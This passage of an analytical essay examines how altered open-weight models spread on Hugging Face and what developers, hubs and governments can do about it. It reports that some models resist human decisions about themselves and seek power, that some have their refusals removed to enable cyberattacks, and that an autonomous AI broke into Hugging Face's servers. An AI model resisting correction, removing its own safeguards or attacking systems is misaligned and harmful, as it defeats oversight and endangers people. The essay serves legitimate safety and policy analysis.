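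The subordinate models sought power least but were the easiest to misuse. The virtuous models reliably refused harmful requests but were the most likely to resist human decisions about them. More obedient models can therefore be less power-seeking, so a hub whose users reward obedience might mainly increase misuse.

That reassurance applies to models deliberately trained to accept authority. Del Pinal and colleagues also tested a version of Mistral-7B that had been trained to be helpful but not to be safe. It gave unsafe answers to 96 per cent of harmful requests and power-seeking answers to 64.7 per cent of the statements. A model that always agreed would have scored around 50 per cent, because agreement was the power-seeking answer to about half of the statements. Teaching a model to comply does not seem to make it submissive, although a small model's opinions about itself are weak evidence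 of what it would do. A model with its refusals edited out is a different case, since it may keep other effects of its developer's safety training.

An obedient agent can also seek power in pursuit of its user's goal. If someone tells an agent to keep a server running whatever happens, and it takes the instruction literally, it may copy credentials or lock out an administrator without any goal of its own. Likewise, in Hendrycks's story, the firm loosens the agent's limits and the agent then uses that freedom.

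No published study appears to compare popular and unpopular derivatives on agentic harm or power-seeking. Hahm and colleagues tested models they had trained themselves, as did Del Pinal and colleagues. Makers of fine-tunes provide little evidence either. For example, the card for *Qwopus-3.6-27B-Coder*, a fine-tune for coding agents, reports that the model solved 335 of 500 software problems and states that it has had no full safety evaluation. A useful study would run matched agentic fine-tunes of one base model, some popular and some ignored, through scenarios like the 240 above.

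### Breeding or wild evolution

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raise a more basic objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI systems may meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but compare the process to domestication. Wild animals evolved to fight for food and mates because those that did left more offspring, whereas breeders of cattle and dogs decided which animals would reproduce and often chose docile ones. People who select AIs can likewise choose obedience and harmlessness, so competition between AIs need not produce selfish ones.

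The comparison fits a model hub well because a fine-tune can't upload itself, choose who converts it or add to its own likes. It spreads because people find it useful, and resisting them would normally make it less useful. Jackrong's model, for example, gained only the approval of the person who watched its nine-minute run.

But breeding has bad outcomes too. Breeders who wanted flat-faced dogs got dogs that struggle to breathe, because the two traits come together. A hub also has no breeder in the ordinary sense. A farmer has to live with a dangerous bull and so will not breed from it, while the user of a compliant agent may never meet the person it harms. Thousands of users each choose a model for a single purpose, so nobody is responsible for the population of models as a whole.

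Hendrycks could also reply that competition takes away the breeder's freedom to choose. A company that would prefer a cautious agent may feel it has to use a less cautious one if its rivals' agents finish more work. The trade-off in *SEAM* between avoiding harm and completing harmless tasks makes that pressure plausible, at least for current models. Hobbyists on a hub face much less of it, because they don't risk going out of business by picking a slower model. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be very dangerous if they escaped supervision and reproduced by themselves, as domestic animals do when they turn feral.

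### When agents choose the models

Agents already create some of the hub's new repositories, though most of these agents probably act on a person's instructions. The argument would change in several ways if agents also decided which models to download or fine-tune, but no study seems to have examined which community models they pick.

Such an agent could test ten candidates overnight, which few people would bother to do. Downloads would then depend more on behaviour and less on a famous name, making step 2 more realistic. If the agent instead sorted by downloads, it would only increase the lead of models that are already popular. Labonne's automerger worked rather like this, but the models it combined did not influence how it chose.

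That would change if an agent ran on a derivative from the same hub, because a trait could then affect its own copying. Suppose that a share *p* of models have some trait, and that agents make a fraction *a* of all choices and run on models with the trait in the same proportion *p*. People ignore the trait, and so do agents that lack it, so both pick a model with the trait with probability *p*. Agents that have it always choose another model that has it. The share in the next round is

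*p*′ = (1 − *a*)*p* + *a*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*p*] = *p* + *ap*(1 − *p*)

Suppose agents make a fifth of the choices among models, and agents with a certain trait always choose models that share it. If all other choices ignore the trait and it starts in 10 per cent of models, it reaches 11.8 per cent after one round and passes half after 12, even if no user wants it and it isn't useful. If people made all the choices, it would stay at 10 per cent apart from chance. Real preferences would be far weaker, so the example shows only how the mechanism works. Breeding begins to resemble wild evolution here, because the trait spreads by making its carriers choose more of the same.

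For now, agents' downloads from the hub mostly don't spread the models that run those agents. Claude Code, a major source of the hub's agent traffic, normally runs on Anthropic's closed models, which have no descendants by weight on the hub, though they can still influence derivatives through distillation, as they did Jackrong's. Agents could start to spread their own models as more people run coding agents on fine-tunes such as Qwopus and let them select, train and upload the next version.

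## What developers, hubs and governments can still control

Developers still decide which models to publish, hubs which to host, and governments which to prohibit. A developer acts mainly on the modification term of the Price equation, by affecting how easily makers can remove refusals and how much harm the altered model can do. A hub acts mainly on the selection term, by influencing which derivatives people find and copy. Governments can put duties on developers, hubs or makers, but nobody can recall a file that someone has already downloaded.

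### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse requests for dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who removes the refusals can reach it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer can keep that knowledge out of the model from the start.

Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model saw unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched every document for terms typical of research that could help someone make a biological weapon. More than 90 per cent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The strictest filter removed all the rest, about one document in 12. A gentler version used a small language model to restore some harmless documents,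 and took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did badly on questions about the relevant biology but showed no loss of ability elsewhere. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after the main training could resist.

The ability removed was modest, though. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it could answer half of a set of four-choice questions, where guessing would get a quarter right. Larger models might infer some of the missing facts. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped prevent this, but no defence they tested withstood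 a combination of attacks.

Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users such as virologists, whose questions draw on the same documents. Developers have to filter before the main training, so the method doesn't affect the thousands of models already on the hub.

Biology is also an easier case for filtering training data, because much of the dangerous knowledge is in specialised papers. Malware and scam emails rely on ordinary programming and writing skills, which no filter could remove from a useful model. Most makers of refusal-removed models advertise them for general chat or erotic fiction, which filtering would hardly affect. Filtering could therefore make some of the worst uses harder without making these models less popular.

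### Training that resists tampering

In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues tried to protect a model's safeguards with a method called TAR, which simulated attempts to remove them and adjusted the weights until those attempts failed. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of training meant to remove them.

Later tests of TAR were less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues report that two other teams found it struggled to resist further training and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive and delicate. They also report that attackers can consistently undo other safeguards of this kind within several hundred training steps, which a hobbyist could easily run. When a safeguard makes a model worse, it affects every user, including those who never meant to alter the model.

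### Delaying the weights

Some developers hold back the weights while they test a model. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese laboratory Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights of its new GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the effects of that training but not the screening and monitoring systems.

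In September, Anthropic tested the published model. Stokel-Walker reports that the model built working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts and, in a separate test after its refusals were removed, complied with every harmful request. By early October, someone had uploaded a version with its refusals removed, advertised for cyberattacks.

The delay gave defenders two more weeks to prepare, but legitimate users also had to wait two more weeks. That is short compared with the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts that time at four to seven months for hacking skills.

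### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend the account behind it. Its content policy bans content that is designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The clause doesn't mention removing refusals, so a moderator has to decide whether a maker designed an altered model for attacks or only stopped it from refusing to help with them.

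The policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas recorded no change to it up to October 2026, so Hugging Face seems to have kept the same rules while the output of refusal-removed models almost quadrupled. Hugging Face reserves the right to act on new risks that the policy doesn't list, but ConductAtlas points out that the clause gives no criteria for doing so.

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes consent as the core value of the company's approach, covering what users see and how the hub represents people's identities. Consent works well as a standard for a model that makes sexual images of a real person who has plainly not agreed to them, but less well for a text model whose user is happy with every answer and whose victim, if there is one, is a stranger.

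The best-known removal of an altered model shows how unclear it is which models a hub will take down. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 derivative advertised for offensive cyber operations. The same maker's other refusal-removed GLM-5.3 stayed up, with a claim that it refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Another maker's version, described as built for offensive cybersecurity and tested on writing ransomware, also stayed up. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) gives the same account for Taiwanese readers and adds no statement from the company.

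If the rule depended on a model's name, the maker could avoid it by choosing a blander name. The model would behave as before, and researchers who search for such models by name would miss it.

Hugging Face acts faster when the violation is obvious. An outsider, Düzgün, had to find the five models with malicious files, which were all still online on 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup. KIberblick found them disabled two days later. But clear rules don't guarantee action. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models on the hub in December 2025 that were made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, in plain breach of the policy.

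Anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This lets the maker answer the complaint, but it may deter people who don't want to accuse a malware author in public.

### Gates and warnings

Hugging Face also lets uploaders gate a model, so that people must request access before downloading it. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that models have no gate by default, and that a new gate automatically approves anyone who shares their contact details. Uploaders can instead choose to check each request by hand, but honest users may then wait days for access.

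The maker of the deleted GLM-5.3 derivative has set conditions for access to the remaining one. This may discourage casual visitors, and it excludes programs that download without an account. But a maker who wants an audience has little reason to turn people away, and anyone who gains access can upload a copy without those conditions.

Uploaders can also mark a model as "not for all audiences", which makes visitors click through a warning. ConductAtlas describes this as a disclosure tool rather than a verified access control. Adults can get past the warning with one click, and it wouldn't stop a determined child.

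### Changing what the hub promotes

Hugging Face could stop promoting altered models without removing them, for example by keeping them out of the trending list but still showing them to people who search by name. It once similarly hid merges from the default view of its leaderboard. Since the company doesn't publish the trending formula, outsiders can't tell whether it already treats altered models differently.

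The effect of changing a hub's ranking depends on why models without refusals are spreading. In the earlier example of 100 derivatives, selection and deliberate modification together raised the share without refusals from 10 to 32.5 per cent. Suppose a new ranking removed the whole advantage of these models, so that every model had one descendant. Ten descendants would come from models without refusals, and makers would remove refusals from nine of the other 90, so the share would be 19 per cent. If the ranking stayed the same but makers could no longer remove refusals, the share would be 25 per cent. With these invented numbers, changing the ranking lowers the share more than perfect tamper resistance does. Changing the ranking would have much less effect if selection is weak on the actual hub, as the evidence on Heretic suggests it may be.

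When Hugging Face hid models labelled as merges, some makers stopped labelling them. To demote refusal-removed models reliably, Hugging Face would therefore have to send test requests to the models themselves. Testing every upload would mean running about 2,500 new models a day. Testing only those about to enter the trending list would take far less computing, because few models get there.

Hubs could reduce inflated popularity by counting downloads better. The content policy bans incentives for manipulating the hub's figures, such as rewards for likes. This ban may not cover a maker who raises a model's download count with a script, since the maker pays nobody, although a separate ban on unauthorised bots might. Counting each user once a day, as *Economies of Open Intelligence* did, would remove most of the benefit of using such a script without harming ordinary users.

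Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the company that makes these choices, for $12.93 billion. The sale had not closed by 4 December, and Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the hub open to models from every developer and not to require its own chips. The announcement mentions better safety and model evaluation but doesn't discuss rankings or moderation.

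Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the question of whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, so it would rank its own models against everyone else's.

### Licences

A developer can use a licence to set terms for how people use its model. Hugging Face has promoted responsible AI licences, according to its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. These licences forbid certain harmful uses and require makers of derivatives to pass the restrictions on. But about 15 per cent of derivatives carry a different licence from their parent model, often in breach of the parent's terms.

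To enforce its licence, a developer first has to find the breach, which is hard when most models on the hub have no documented parent. It can then send Hugging Face a takedown notice. If the uploader files an objection that meets the legal requirements, the developer has 14 American business days to take legal action, according to the policy as quoted by ConductAtlas. The developer would therefore have to take a hobbyist to court whom it may know only by a username, and lawyers still disagree about whether copyright protects weights. No developer appears to have publicly sued anyone for removing a model's refusals.

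Some licences do little to control how a model is used. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only for businesses above a very high size threshold. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an Italian analysis, concludes that for everyone else it works like MIT, one of the most permissive licences. The smaller Flash version uses MIT. Stricter terms would mainly affect companies that check licence terms, since someone who wants a model for fraud is unlikely to care about them.

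### Why European rules miss most derivatives

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it made the model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who alters a model also becomes a provider if the alteration took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk (the most capable ones) and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier who exceeds the threshold becomes a provider, with duties limited to the modification.

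Almost no community derivative comes close. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so when someone retrains all of a model's weights, the parameters cancel out and the comparison comes down to tokens:

compute for the alteration ÷ compute for the original ≈ tokens in the alteration ÷ tokens in the original

The heaviest hostile training in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, or 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion used in the original training. The threshold for becoming a provider is about 600 times higher. Jackrong's two datasets together had about 3,700 examples. If each example was 10,000 tokens long and Jackrong trained on all of them three times, the total would be 111 million tokens. Even if Alibaba had trained the original model on only a trillion tokens, which would be few for a modern model, Jackrong would have needed 3,000 times that total to become a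 provider.

The fixed compute thresholds are also out of hobbyists' reach. The hobbyist who repaired a stacked model with 14 hours of training used a single consumer graphics card, which can do perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second. To reach a third of 10²³ operations, the card would have to run continuously for more than ten years. Merging models and editing out refusals involve little or no training.

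The threshold spares hobbyists and small firms a good deal of paperwork. But computing power is a poor guide to danger here, because removing a model's refusals takes less of it than most other changes. Even a modifier above the threshold would mostly have to provide documentation, because the Act requires providers to assess and reduce serious risks only for models with systemic risk.

### Rules aimed at hubs and base models

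Since December 2024, Australia has imposed duties on sites that distribute AI models. Hugging Face's policy now requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk of their content generating child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this clause as a duty on Australian users. Read literally, it could cover a text model that has had its refusals removed and writes terrorist propaganda on request. There appears to be no public case of Hugging Face applying it this way.

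In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of models with their refusals removed. Representative Andy Ogles called it frightening how easily people could get them on "the black market", but WYSU points out that they are openly available on Hugging Face and GitHub. No bill specifically on altered models seems to have followed. An executive order in June set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release, which applies to their original developers.

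Counterterrorism specialists have proposed that developers try to remove the refusals from their own models before publishing the weights, and report the results. No major developer appears to have published such a test. The test would not disadvantage users unless the result led the developer to hold the model back. The specialists also want model hubs and companies that run altered models for customers to share responsibility for misuse.

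The US government has also considered restricting open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and more than twenty other companies signed a letter urging the government to support open models, Fortune (2026) reports. A ban on publishing would stop new derivatives at the source, but it would also take the models away from everyone who uses them for ordinary work. It would be hard to apply to Chinese developers, whose models are the most common base for new derivatives, and it couldn't affect weights already in circulation.

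### What a takedown cannot undo

When Hugging Face removes a model, people who downloaded it keep their copies, and so do other sites that host it. Models derived from it also remain. If the hub removed Empero's fine-tune of Qwen3.5-9B, ZeroXClem's merge and bingleai's conversions would still contain the effects of that fine-tuning.

Models deleted from one hub can reappear on another. In the largest known purge, Civitai, a site for image-generation models, changed its rules in May 2025 and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, using a list of the deleted models from University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic. That is at most about a tenth of the deleted models, but Hugging Face has its own rules against sexual content made without consent, and more copies may be on sites that nobody checked.

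Removing a model from a hub slows its spread. A re-uploaded copy starts with no downloads, no likes and no place in the listings, so it loses any early lead the original had. Links to the old page also stop working. Attention to a typical model lasts about six weeks, so a takedown in the first few days prevents most of the downloads the model would have had, while one after two months prevents few.

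Removing every altered model would still leave the originals and the software that alters them. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic, one such program, publicly available in case hubs start deleting its output.

### Whether hubs should host altered models

Weidmann argues from user autonomy that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, power structures will become permanent. He also says that, according to 何, most demand comes from legitimate research, though nobody has measured this.

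In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI later disclosed that its models were responsible. Boudier (2026) writes in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models and failed. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The incident is good evidence that defenders need models they can run themselves, but weaker evidence for hosting versions with refusals removed, because Z.ai's original model was enough.

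Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals but calls a free supply of them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, also considers them a problem. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, particularly since nobody controls a model after release. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the consortium that held the demonstration for Congress, worries most about isolated people. He told NPR that some altered models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement.

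Much of the disagreement is about what hosting adds when anyone can remove a model's refusals at home. Woodward concedes that determined criminals can do this themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the altered model to everyone. The difference is probably small for the largest models, because someone who has or can rent the equipment to run hundreds of billions of parameters can usually alter them as well. Hosting matters more for models that fit on a home computer, where many users would never bother to remove refusals with Heretic but will open a file that someone else has prepared. These models are also less capable, so hosting probably adds more to careless, impulsive or petty misuse than to expert attacks.

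Andrew Arditi, whose research in 2024 helped make this kind of editing possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels torn. He would like people to be able to adapt a model to their purposes without removing nearly all its limits. A security firm might then have a model that writes attack code but still refuses to help with a bomb. The startup Abliteration offers something like this, since it still blocks a few subjects. It can enforce those limits because customers use the model through its service and don't get the weights.
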